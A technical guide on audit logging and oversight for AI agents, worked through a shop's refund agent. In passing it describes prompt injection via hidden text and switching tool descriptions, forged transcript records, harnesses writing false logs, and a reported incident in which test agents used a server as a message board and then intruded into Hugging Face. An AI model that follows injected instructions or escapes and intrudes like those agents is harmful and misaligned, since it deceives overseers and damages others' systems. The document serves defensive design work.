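A tool's name may not be enough to identify it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency's guidance on a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, warns that tools from different sources can have the same name. It also describes a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. The log entry should therefore name the server and include a hash of the tool description that the model read.

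The policy version is easy to leave out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a trace can record tool calls without the version of the policy that allowed them. The refund limit and the permitted age of an exchange rate may both change later.

The log should also record refused calls. A dozen refused requests for refunds above €500 within an hour could be the only sign that someone is trying to manipulate the agent. Calls that only read data should be logged too, because they can expose private information. The entry for an order lookup should identify the customers whose records were returned, even if it doesn't copy the records.

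### Why an attempt needs its own entry

The harness should write the attempt entry before it sends the request, and the result entry after the reply arrives. If it wrote a single entry after the call and crashed while waiting, money could leave the shop without any record. If it wrote a single entry before the call, a successful payment and a rejected one would look the same in the log.

With separate entries for the attempt and the result, a crash leaves an attempt without a result, which is easy to search for. The payment may still have gone through, since the harness may have crashed either just before sending the request or just after the payment system paid. The shop has to check the payment's status in the payment system and record it in a linked entry.

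Before making a tool call, the harness has to wait for the log store to confirm the entry recording the attempt. Otherwise, a crash could leave no record of the call. If each confirmation takes 10 milliseconds, three tool calls add 30 milliseconds to a case. When the log store is down, the harness should hold refunds, since customers can wait an hour, but a safety system that closes a gas valve should act first and record the action when it can.

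### A payment request that times out

Suppose instead that the harness sends the request for €80 at 14:05:10 and receives no reply within ten seconds. The request may have been lost, the payment system may still be processing it, or the payment may have gone through but the reply was lost. The harness cannot distinguish between these cases, so the result entry should read "no reply after 10 seconds, outcome unknown" rather than "failed".

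At 14:05:25, the harness retries the request, and the payment system returns "accepted". Without an identifier linking the two requests, the payment system would treat the second as a new instruction. The customer could have received €80 or €160, and the shop's log would show a timeout followed by a success in either case. The payment system's records could also be ambiguous, because two €80 payments to one customer might be refunds for two pairs of boots.

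An attempt identifier solves this problem. The harness creates this label for one intended payment, stores it in the attempt entry and sends it with every try.

| What happened to the first request | Retry without an attempt identifier | Retry with one |
|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | Pays €80 | Pays €80 |
| The payment system paid, but its reply was lost | Pays another €80, for a total of €160 | Pays nothing more and returns the original result |

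If the returned result gives a payment time of 14:05:12, the first request made the payment, because the second did not go out until 14:05:25.

The payment system has to store each attempt identifier and check new requests against it. If it deletes identifiers after 24 hours, a retry two days later will make the payment again. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, and the NSA warns that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not directly enforce idempotency. If a payment system doesn't support attempt identifiers, the harness should look up the first payment before it retries, and pass the case to an employee if it is unclear whether that payment went through.

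The identifier should be based on the refund itself, for example "order 7731, item 2". If the harness reports the timeout to the model, the model may request the refund again. The second request is a new tool call with its own number, so an identifier based on that number would make the repeated refund look like a new one.

MCP's request numbers are unsuitable for the same reason. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the version of 28 July 2026, requires a client to resend a request under a new number if the connection breaks during the reply. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires a server to treat a closed reply connection as a cancellation, which means it should stop work as soon as practical and must send nothing more about that request. If the server had already made a payment, the client would never receive its confirmation.

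The request number can also change when nothing has gone wrong. If a tool needs more information from the user, the client repeats the call with the answer attached and a new request number. Counting request numbers would therefore overestimate how many refunds were made.

### How a trace identifier passes between systems

An attempt identifier belongs to one payment, while a trace identifier covers the whole refund case. W3C Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines how one system passes a trace identifier to the next. The sender attaches a short text called `traceparent`, which contains a version number, the 32-character trace identifier, a 16-character identifier for the step that made the call, and flags. The receiver keeps the trace identifier, creates a new identifier for its own step and records the sender's step as the parent.

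In the timeout case, the resulting tree might look like this, with single letters in place of the real identifiers:

| Step | Recorded by | Identifier | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund case | Harness | A | None |
| Model call | Harness | B | A |
| "Issue refund" tool call | Harness | C | A |
| Payment request, try 1 | Harness | D | C |
| €80 payment | Payment system | E | D |
| Payment request, try 2 | Harness | F | C |
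| Original result returned | Payment system | G | F |

The payment's parent is D, so the first try paid the customer. The second try only returned the original result again. A reader of the logs can work this out without comparing the two systems' clocks.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses the W3C format and puts the values in each message's metadata. Both sides need software that handles these values. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has to modify private parts of version 1 of MCP's Python software to read them on the server side. Version 2 passes them on natively. An outside bank may ignore the values, so the shop should also log the bank's own payment reference.

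A trace identifier groups log entries but does not prove who sent a request, because anyone can copy it. A related field called "baggage" can carry other values from system to system. The shop should keep customers' names out of this field because every company further along the chain could receive them.

One flag indicates whether the sender may have recorded its part of the trace. Many companies record only a sample of traces, so the shop should make sure its tracing software records every payment trace.

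### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software a common format for traces. It calls the record of one step a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for a tool call:

| Information | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|
| Type of operation | Required |
| Type of error | Required if the call fails |
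| Tool name | Recommended |
| Tool-call identifier, tool type and description | Recommended if available |
| Parameters and result | Only if the user opts in |
| Credential, authority, approval and attempt identifier | No field in the list |

A log with only the default fields could show that the agent called "issue refund" without an error, but the entry would look the same for a refund of €8 as for one of €8,000.

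The conventions leave out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default because these are often large and sensitive. OpenTelemetry suggests that developers who want to keep them either put them in the span, which suits test systems, or store them elsewhere and put a reference in the span. It recommends the second option for live systems with a lot of data or sensitive content.

Spans are also a poor substitute for attempt entries. OpenTelemetry's standard software exports a span only after the step ends, so a crash during a payment can destroy the only record of it. The shop should write the attempt as a separate log entry with the same trace identifier.

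The conventions may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and that, as of 21 August, they had the status "Development" and no official release. An organization that adopts them should record which version it uses, because a renamed field could otherwise look like missing data.

### What the Model Context Protocol records

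MCP has a logging feature through which a server can send messages to the agent's side, but Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) marks it as deprecated from the version of 28 July 2026. The feature remains in the specification for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* lists no replacement inside the protocol and recommends that developers write to the server program's own error output or use OpenTelemetry.

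While the feature remains, a server must not send log messages about a request unless the request sets a log level. These messages are not a full audit record, since the server controls what it reports and must leave out personal information and secrets.

MCP's official Python software creates a span by default for each message that a server receives. But according to Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry*, these spans have no effect until the operator installs OpenTelemetry's own software and an exporter, the component that sends spans to storage. A developer could read that tracing is on by default and still have no records. With an exporter in place, a tool call's span records the method, protocol version, request number and tool name, and marks errors. The shop would have to add the refund amount itself.

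*opentelemetry-instrumentation-mcp 0.60.0* (George, 2026) is an add-on that stores prompts and model outputs unless the user turns this off. A company that installed it without checking this setting could record customers' messages in its traces. The NSA found in May 2026 that many MCP implementations either kept no logs or recorded only minimal operational data. It recommends logging every tool call with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result.

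### Delegated authority

Suppose the shop hires a returns company whose AI agent inspects damaged goods and orders replacements from a supplier on the shop's account. The shop's manager allows replacements worth up to €200. For the boots, the refund agent asks the returns company's agent to order one pair for no more than €80 before 18:00. If the supplier receives an order for €300, the shop needs to know who exceeded their authority.

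A delegation record should state who gave the authority and who received it, the task, the spending limit, the expiry time and whether the recipient may pass the authority on. It should also link to the previous delegation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that authority should only shrink as it is passed on. In the shop's case, the spending limit falls from €200 to €80, so the delegation records would show that nobody had authorised an order for €300.

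These records show whether an agent was allowed to act, but not what prompted it. If hidden text in a customer's photo made the returns company's agent order the wrong boots for €75, every delegation record would look normal. Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish the path of authority from the path of information, and want the harness or another checkpoint to check both before each call. The log needs to record the sources of both the content and the authority.

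An agent with more access than the person using it can also accidentally let that person exceed their authority. An employee who may refund only €50 could request a €300 refund through an agent whose credential allows €500, and the payment system would accept the credential and pay. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. For the log to reveal it, the tool-call entry has to identify the employee and the limit that applied to them.

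### Shared accounts and different clocks

If the refund agent, the warehouse agent and a nightly script all use one payment account, the payment system's log will record every payment under that account. The shop should give each of them its own credential, and number the copies if it runs several of one at once. The shop will then have more credentials to issue, replace and cancel, but it can cut off one faulty agent without stopping the others.

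The agent's name in a message is weaker evidence of who sent it. Under the July version of MCP, clients should identify themselves with every request, but they supply their own names. The NSA found that many implementations had no authentication, so a request labelled "refund agent" could come from any program that can reach the server.

Clocks on different machines rarely agree exactly, so combined logs can show events in the wrong order. Suppose the harness sends a request at 14:05:10.0 and receives the reply at 14:05:10.8, but the payment system's log records the payment at 14:05:09.1, before the request was sent. The payment must have happened between the two times on the harness's clock, so the payment system's clock was between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds behind. This calculation uses the time of the reply, so it doesn't work for the request that timed out. Both companies should regularly check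 their clocks against a common reference and log the difference.

### Who keeps the joined record

In the boots case, the shop, the returns company and the supplier each hold part of the evidence. Leaving it with them costs little and limits the spread of private data, but if the returns company deletes its logs after 30 days, the evidence from the middle of the chain is lost. The shop could collect everything, but it would then hold the other companies' confidential data and could alter evidence against itself. An independent custodian would reduce the risk of tampering, but would require another contract and another copy that could leak.

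For most shops, it makes sense for each company to keep its own full record for an agreed period, under a shared trace identifier. The shop can keep an index of the delegations, attempt identifiers and hashes of the messages exchanged, because customers will bring any complaints to it. The contract should also say how quickly each company must produce its entries so that, for instance, investigators can match them after an incident.

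Proposals from 2026 would strengthen these records but make the logging harder to run. Surapani and colleagues propose a separate authorisation decision for every tool call, instead of one broad permission at the start. The NSA recommends cryptographic signatures and expiry times on messages, and protection against someone resending an old message. A signature would let the supplier show that an order came from someone who held the returns company's key.

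The extra data would need little storage. Three tool calls in each of 20,000 daily cases, with an extra 1 KB of authorisation data per call, add 60 MB a day, or about 11 GB over 183 days. Managing the keys and persuading every company in the chain to accept the same fields would take far more effort. These measures would also not solve every problem. Surapani and colleagues identify enforcement while the agent is running as a major gap, along with limits on the combined effect of separately permitted actions. For example, thousands of permitted order lookups could add up to a copy of the customer list.

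Shi and DiFranzo want to be able to follow each action from the permission behind it to any later correction or challenge. They examined 63 public papers, documents and other sources on agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what agents did, but only two clearly showed ways to recover from a wrong action, and only one clearly showed ways for people to challenge such an action. The sample favoured sources with detailed technical descriptions, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Still, a customer can't do much with a trace that only engineers can open. Shi and DiFranzo recommend different views for different readers, linked by a shared action identifier. The customer's view of the boots refund might contain only the amount, the reason, the responsible department and a way to object.

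### Harness, gateway or receiving system

The shop can record interactions in the harness, in the receiving system, or in a gateway, which is a separate program that all tool calls pass through.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The model's input and request, approvals, and the text returned to the model | Calls that bypass the harness; the final effect on the other system |
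| Gateway | Calls from many agents, including those it blocks, and the replies | The model's full input; calls that take another route; changes after the reply |
| Receiving system | The actual change, including changes by people and other programs | Requests that never arrived; the reason for the request; which agent sent it, if several share an account |

The harness has the most context, but it also handles text from outsiders, so an attacker who takes control of it could falsify its entries. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all four ran their file access controls at the same privilege level as their input processing. A record on a separate machine would be harder for such an attacker to reach.

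MCP makes some of a gateway's work easier. Under the July version, web requests carry the method and, for tool calls, the tool's name in their headers, where a gateway can read them without opening the message. A server can also have selected parameters copied into the headers, but only if they are text, whole numbers or true/false values. A refund amount can be copied if the tool defines it as a whole number, such as 8,000 cents, but not if the tool defines it as a decimal number, such as 80.00. To record a decimal amount, the gateway would have to read the message itself. NSA considers security gateways built for MCP limited and still immature, and advises caution with them.

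If the shop has one refund agent and one payment system, it should start with records in the harness and the payment system, because together they cover the request and its effect. Comparing them can also reveal payments that bypassed the harness. A gateway becomes worth adding when the shop runs several agents from different suppliers, since it can record all their calls in one format even if their harnesses log different things.

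## Keeping logs intact, private and available

Comparing the harness's entries with the payment system's books only works if nobody has changed either of them. The shop's own staff are best placed to change the refund agent's log. An engineer who let the agent use a 21-hour-old exchange rate might change "21 hours" to "21 minutes" before the auditors arrive. An intruder who had sent refunds to the wrong account would want to delete the entries that show how. The agent itself could also damage the log, either by following hidden instructions in a customer's email or while clearing space on a full disk.

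Some agents can easily alter their own logs because their transcripts are in files that their tools can modify. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three programming agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When the researchers put a forged record into a saved transcript and resumed the session, all three agents loaded the record as a message from the user. The tests also showed that blocking a change in one tool offers little protection, since an agent can still use the command line to make a change that its file-editing tool refuses.

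Because the log is used to check the agent, the agent should not be able to change stored entries through any of its tools. Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the agent's runtime (the harness) write to the log. In the shop, the harness can send each entry to a log store on another machine, using a credential that only allows it to add entries. An attacker who took over the harness could then add false entries but could not change or delete earlier ones.

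The log store itself has to enforce this rule. *memorywire* (2026), which describes software for agents' memory, calls its audit log append-only "by code convention". The program only adds rows, but the log is an ordinary database file, so anyone with write access can delete rows. Storage that refuses deletions for a fixed period is safer. But if the shop also controls that storage, outsiders still have to trust the shop, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

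### Hash chains

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable, even if the log's owner made them. The log store computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The table shows three entries from the £100 refund, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. Someone later changes entry 2 to read "21 minutes old".

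| Entry | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund of £100 approved | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2. Stored rate of 1.20 used, 21 hours old | 7c1e | b04a |
| 3. €120 paid | e25d | 91f6 |

An auditor who recomputes the hashes gets b04a for entry 2, while the log still has 7c1e. If the engineer replaces 7c1e with b04a, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash depends on the one before it. The engineer would have to recompute every later hash as well. The log would then be consistent again, but its final hash would be 91f6 instead of e25d, a change that only someone who had kept the original hash could detect.

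The shop therefore has to lodge the latest hash with an outside party, and should lodge the number of entries too. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log missing its last 500 entries looks the same as a complete but shorter log. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), which describes an open-source logging tool for agents, gives a similar example in which an operator deletes a day of embarrassing entries, recomputes the chain, and still has a file that passes every internal check.

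The outside party learns almost nothing about customers from a hash and a count. This party could be an auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain, which is a shared record that no single organisation controls. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, uses a timestamping service. The paper notes that if the service is a qualified provider under the EU's eIDAS regulation, the law presumes the timestamped record is intact.

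The shop also has to decide how often to lodge the hash, because it can still rewrite any entry recorded since it last did so. If it lodges the hash hourly, it could rewrite up to about 10,000 entries.

### Proving that one entry belongs

Suppose a customer's lawyer wants proof that the entry for one refund was in the log on the day of the decision. With a hash chain alone, the shop would have to supply every later entry up to the lodged hash, including those about other customers.

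A Merkle tree avoids this. The log store hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until one hash, called the root, is left. The shop's 240,000 daily entries are reduced to 120,000 hashes after the first round, 60,000 after the second, and only the root after the eighteenth. The shop gives the root to the outside party.

To prove that an entry is in the log, the shop supplies the entry and the one neighbouring hash needed at each of the 18 rounds. The lawyer combines them in order and checks that the result matches the lodged root. With the common SHA-256 function, each hash takes 32 bytes, so the 18 hashes take 576 bytes. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. The lawyer sees hashes of other customers' entries but not the entries.

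The method is well established. *Right to History* (2026) describes its use in Certificate Transparency, which publicly records billions of website security certificates.

### A system built for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that combines these methods. For each action, the prototype records eight kinds of information, including what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, who approved the action and what changed. It omits the model's reasoning text, partly because the text varies between models and may be private. It links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 entries. It hashes each tree's root together with the previous result, so a missing batch breaks the sequence, and publishes the new result on a blockchain.

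| Measure | Ordinary log | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per entry | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
| Storage per entry | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

For the shop's 240,000 daily entries, the difference would be less than seven seconds of computing and about 58 MB of storage. Most of the extra storage comes from the more detailed entries, since the chain and the trees add only 36 bytes per entry. The delay is uneven because the program also prepares and signs a blockchain transaction at every hundredth entry, which takes around 30 milliseconds. A live system could do this in the background.

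Publishing the hashes cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The shop would pay about $5.50 a day on the cheaper network. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest append-only storage instead of a blockchain for internal audits, and a timestamping service or a shared public log when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. A blockchain is most useful when two companies in a dispute have never agreed on whom to trust.

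The researchers also tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry, which has no later hash to check it against, but the Merkle trees detected those too. Only the published hashes exposed a forked log, in which an operator keeps two versions and shows each to a different reader. The tests used mostly artificial data, with only 38 entries from real agent runs, so they are better evidence about overhead and design than about resistance to a determined attacker.

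*AuditWeave* (2026) also suggests that processing time is rarely a reason to avoid hash chains. Adding entries to its chained log took 93 times as long as adding items to a plain list in memory, but the log still handled about 44,600 entries a second on one processor core. The shop produces fewer than three entries a second.

### What a valid chain leaves open

Hash chains and Merkle trees reveal later changes to what the log store recorded. They can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness recorded everything. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a programming agent's harness a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

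The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Finding missing entries requires a second, independent record to compare with the log, so an intact chain is weak evidence that logs are "complete and tamper-proof". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) treats completeness as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, and says it is impossible to establish that a log is tamper-proof. Someone can still alter or destroy a chained log, although an auditor can detect it.

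A lodged hash also cannot restore lost content, so the shop needs a second copy of the log, stored elsewhere and controlled by a different administrator.

### When logging fails

If a log store fills up, crashes or loses its network connection, the organisation running the agent has to decide whether to stop it or let it continue without a record. NIST's security catalogue requires organisations to alert staff when logging fails, but lets each one choose what else to do.

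| | Stop the agent | Carry on unlogged |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a one-hour failure | About 830 customers wait | About 830 cases have no entries |
| How an attacker could exploit it | Block all refunds by attacking the log store | Disable the log, then steal without leaving a record |
| When it is right | Waiting does little harm, and errors are hard to find or reverse without a record | Waiting could injure someone |

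The refund agent should therefore hold payments, since the shop may never recover money it can't trace. A hospital system that warns nurses when a patient stops breathing should carry on. Systems between these extremes can keep running their harmless functions. For example, the refund agent could still tell customers about the returns policy while it holds payments.

A local buffer can let the shop face this choice less often. The harness writes entries to its own disk while the log store is down and sends them on afterwards. The shop's entries take up 0.48 GB a day, so a 10 GB disk would hold about 20 days of them, or four days if it also stored the model-call content. But an attacker who controls the harness could change entries while they are in the buffer, so the shop might allow only an hour of buffering before it stops payments.

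Failing to lodge the latest hash with the outside party is less serious, because the log store is still recording and chaining entries. The Agent Flight Recorder keeps running when this happens, but the period in which someone could rewrite the log grows until the connection returns. An operator could also delay lodging on purpose, so the outside party should raise an alarm when an expected hash does not arrive.

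Logging can also fail partially. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether anyone can alter a log and whether the log stays complete under heavy load. On the busiest day after Christmas, the shop's log store might drop one entry in 50. If the store hasn't confirmed an entry, the harness should treat that as a logging failure.

If a system keeps running without logging, its operator should record when the gap began and ended. The shop could reconstruct some of the missing entries from the payment system's records, but it should label them as reconstructions.

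### Keeping less personal data

A log that is hard to alter can also keep private information for longer than anyone needs it, such as a customer's message explaining that they were ill or that a relative has died. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. For example, an entry about a late return needs the purchase date, the return date and the amount, but not the delivery address.

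Where an entry has to identify a customer, it can use a pseudonym such as "customer 48213", with the customer's name kept in a separate table. The number should be random, because if the shop used a hash of the customer's email address, anyone with a list of addresses could hash each one and look for a match. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording who authorised an agent, similarly recommends using meaningless identifiers and leaving out names that the receiving agent does not need. Pseudonymous entries usually remain personal data for the shop, because it can still look up the name.

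Redaction at capture means removing sensitive details before the log store receives them. Zorz reports that halo-record stores hashes of tool arguments and a redacted summary, and finds what to redact by looking for common formats of passwords and personal data. This works well for a card number but would probably miss "my mother is in hospital after a stroke". Redaction can also remove evidence. In the dispute over the €60 coat, the deciding fact was the customer's statement that they had posted it on 30 March. The shop should always redact card numbers and passwords, but keep customers' messages, encrypted and with restricted access.

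Restricting access works best in tiers:

| Reader | What they can open |
|---|---|
| Operations staff | Times, event types, errors and pseudonyms |
| Complaints staff | Decisions and messages in the cases they are handling |
| Investigators and auditors | Full content of specified cases, after approval |
| Log administrators | Storage settings and hashes, but no decryption keys |

The log store should record every time someone opens personal content, so that the shop can find out if an employee reads a neighbour's refund case. The person who runs the agent shouldn't also administer its log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes deployers responsible for protecting logs, so the shop can't leave these settings to the agent's supplier.

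Encryption can limit access to specific log entries. In the Agent Flight Recorder, each entry has its own key, so an auditor who investigates three entries out of a thousand receives three keys. But the system computes these keys from a key for the whole batch, and a court that obtained the batch key could read every entry in it. *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) describes storage software that decrypts log entries in batches when a regulator asks for them. Batches require fewer keys, but the shop would have to filter out unrelated customers' entries.

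### Deleting from a log that nobody can change

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to erase their personal data. The company can refuse in some cases, for example if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. Otherwise, it has to erase the data from a log designed to prevent deletion, and removing an entry would break the log's hash chain.

The shop can resolve this conflict by encrypting personal content under keys that it can destroy:

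1. The log store splits each entry into a permanent part, with the time, event type and a random case number, and a personal part, with the name and messages.
2. It encrypts the personal part under a key used only for that customer, and keeps the key outside the log.
3. It includes the hash of the encrypted text in the chain.
4. When the customer asks for erasure, the shop destroys every copy of the key and adds an entry recording that it did so.

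The customer's messages are then unreadable, but every hash still matches. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling agents' permissions, goes further by deleting the encrypted content itself when the retention period ends. It keeps the rest of the log entry, and the chain still passes verification because it depends only on a hash of the content.

Small design choices can undermine the method. Destroying the key for one entry in the Agent Flight Recorder has no effect on its own, because anyone with the batch key can recompute the entry's key. The operator has to destroy or replace the batch key, which also affects the other entries in the batch. A hash of the original text is also a weakness, because someone could test guesses against it, for example from a list of names and addresses. Hashing the encrypted text instead avoids this problem.

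*NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agents' runs, uses a separate encryption key for each person. But it encrypts only personal data that it detects in text, and only if the operator turned on the feature before the run. It does not cover images or very large files. Its erasure commands also used to report success without doing anything. After destroying a key, the shop should therefore try to open the customer's entries and confirm that it can't.

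It is still uncertain whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR. *aiAuthZ* presents the conflict as solved, while *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026), which deletes content but keeps its hash, leaves the legal question open. Bindschaedler and colleagues also make no legal claim, and expect the answer to depend on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining information can be linked to a person. In the shop, an entry for "€40 paid at 10:31:09" would remain after the key was destroyed, and the payment system's records would show who received the money. A forgotten copy of the key in a backup would make the messages readable again.

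A cautious organization would destroy the key immediately, then delete the encrypted text when the retention period ends. It can start a new hash chain each day, delete each day's logs when they expire, and keep that day's final hash so that the remaining logs can still pass verification.

### Setting a retention period

A retention period should cover the time people take to notice a harm and the time needed to investigate it. The shop can estimate both from past cases. If 99% of complaints about refunds arrive within 150 days and an investigation takes up to 30 days, it needs to keep the entries for about 180 days, which is close to the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems.

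The GDPR, by contrast, prohibits keeping personal data for longer than necessary. A single retention period for the whole log would be too long for customers' messages or too short for records of updates, so the shop should set a separate period for each kind of record.

| Record | Why someone might need it | Privacy cost | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's full inputs and outputs | To test why a decision came out as it did | High | 30 days, or longer for disputed and flagged cases |
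| Refund entries | To answer complaints and correct payments | Moderate, with pseudonyms | 183 days |
| Updates to the model, prompts and rules | To explain a pattern that emerges years later | Very low | Five years |
| Daily hashes and entry counts | To verify the remaining entries | Very low | As long as any entry they cover |

These periods suit refunds because most customers can see from their bank statement that something is wrong. A credit-scoring system would need to keep its decision entries for years, preferably under pseudonyms, because bias may show up only when researchers compare thousands of decisions. Tax law may require the shop to keep payment records for longer than 183 days, but the shop can usually use its accounts for this without keeping the agent's log.

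When a dispute begins, the shop has to suspend deletion of the relevant records (a legal hold). The hold should cover only the affected cases, such as the 312 overpaid refunds. *NovaFabric* applies every hold to its whole store of records, so one customer's lawsuit would delay the erasure of everyone else's records.

### The model supplier's copy

If the shop rents its model, the supplier may keep a second copy of customers' messages under its own rules. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) states that the company removes the inputs and outputs of its programming interface (API) from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. Some endpoints also store content so that an application can continue earlier work, and business customers control how long that content is kept. Under a zero-retention contract, OpenAI does not log inputs or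 outputs.

Zero retention protects customers' privacy, but it makes the shop's own log the only copy. The supplier's copy can matter in a refund dispute because the supplier has no stake in the outcome. In one set of tests by Dai and colleagues, the model provider's stored copy of every call exactly matched an independent record kept outside the harness. With ordinary 30-day retention, the shop could request the supplier's copy for a complaint in the second week but not in the third month. A shop that has its own protected log and handles sensitive messages should usually choose zero retention. A shop that keeps 30-day retention has to include those 30 days when it tells customers how long deletion takes.

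### The ChatGPT preservation order

A court can override a supplier's retention terms, as happened to OpenAI's customers in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers had sued the company for copyright infringement and wanted to search ChatGPT's outputs for copies of their articles. In January, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all output logs. According to *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), she asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI opposed a general preservation order, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

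On 13 May, Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without a zero-retention contract. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were exempt. A shop that used the ordinary API could therefore have been unable to keep a promise to delete its customers' data after 30 days.

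OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its privacy commitments. District Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider it on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he accepted the inference that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If that inference is right, the remaining chats would be a biased sample. The shop's logs could become biased in the same way if customers who had made fraudulent claims were the most likely to request erasure.

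OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the publishers had identified.

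In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had not explained how this would endanger users' privacy when the court already restricted how evidence could be used. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts.

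The dispute over deletion continued on 9 July 2026, when the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* summarises their accusations that OpenAI deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them. OpenAI has said it limits log sharing to protect users' privacy. No ruling on the request appears to have been published by early December, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported in November that the copyright claims were also undecided. A company that deletes logs on a schedule can prepare for such accusations by recording when each legal hold began, which cases it covers and which logs had already been deleted on schedule.

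## Using logs for oversight

As well as protecting the refund agent's log, the shop needs someone to read it to find out whether the agent is working well. The log grows by 240,000 entries a day. The shop uses routine review to look for faults that nobody has reported yet. Once someone has found a fault, the shop uses incident reconstruction to work out what happened, whom it affected and what caused it.

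### Routine review

The shop can combine live alerts, periodic samples and trend checks, each of which suits a different kind of fault.

| Review | How it works | A fault it suits | Who acts, and what they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live alert | Software tests each entry as it arrives | A refund larger than the purchase price | The duty engineer may stop payments at once |
| Periodic sample | Employees read some of yesterday's cases | A deduction that ignored the customer's explanation | Complaints staff correct the refund and report any mistake they see twice |
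| Trend check | Software compares totals with earlier periods | Smaller refunds for customers in one country | The head of customer service may order an investigation or restore the previous model |

The people in the last column need the authority to act before they know the cause. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual network activity during a security test of its models. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to the right test and saw that agents were using an internal server as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Two weeks later, agents in the same type of test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

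OpenAI has since made pausing the default when responders are unsure. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page. The shop could adopt the same default, since a customer can usually wait an hour for a refund.

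Faults can occur outside office hours. The intruding agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A post-mortem of the incident, summarised by the security training organisation SANS, also recommends giving every agent a named human owner and deciding in advance who may shut it down.

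Signals that are too weak to justify an alert on their own can justify one together. SANS reports that the agents' early probing produced signals that each fell below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face's software found the intrusion by connecting several signals. In the shop, a failed order lookup, a change of bank details and a refund just under the €500 limit could each be innocent, but the system could send an alert when all three appear in one case.

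### What a 2% sample finds

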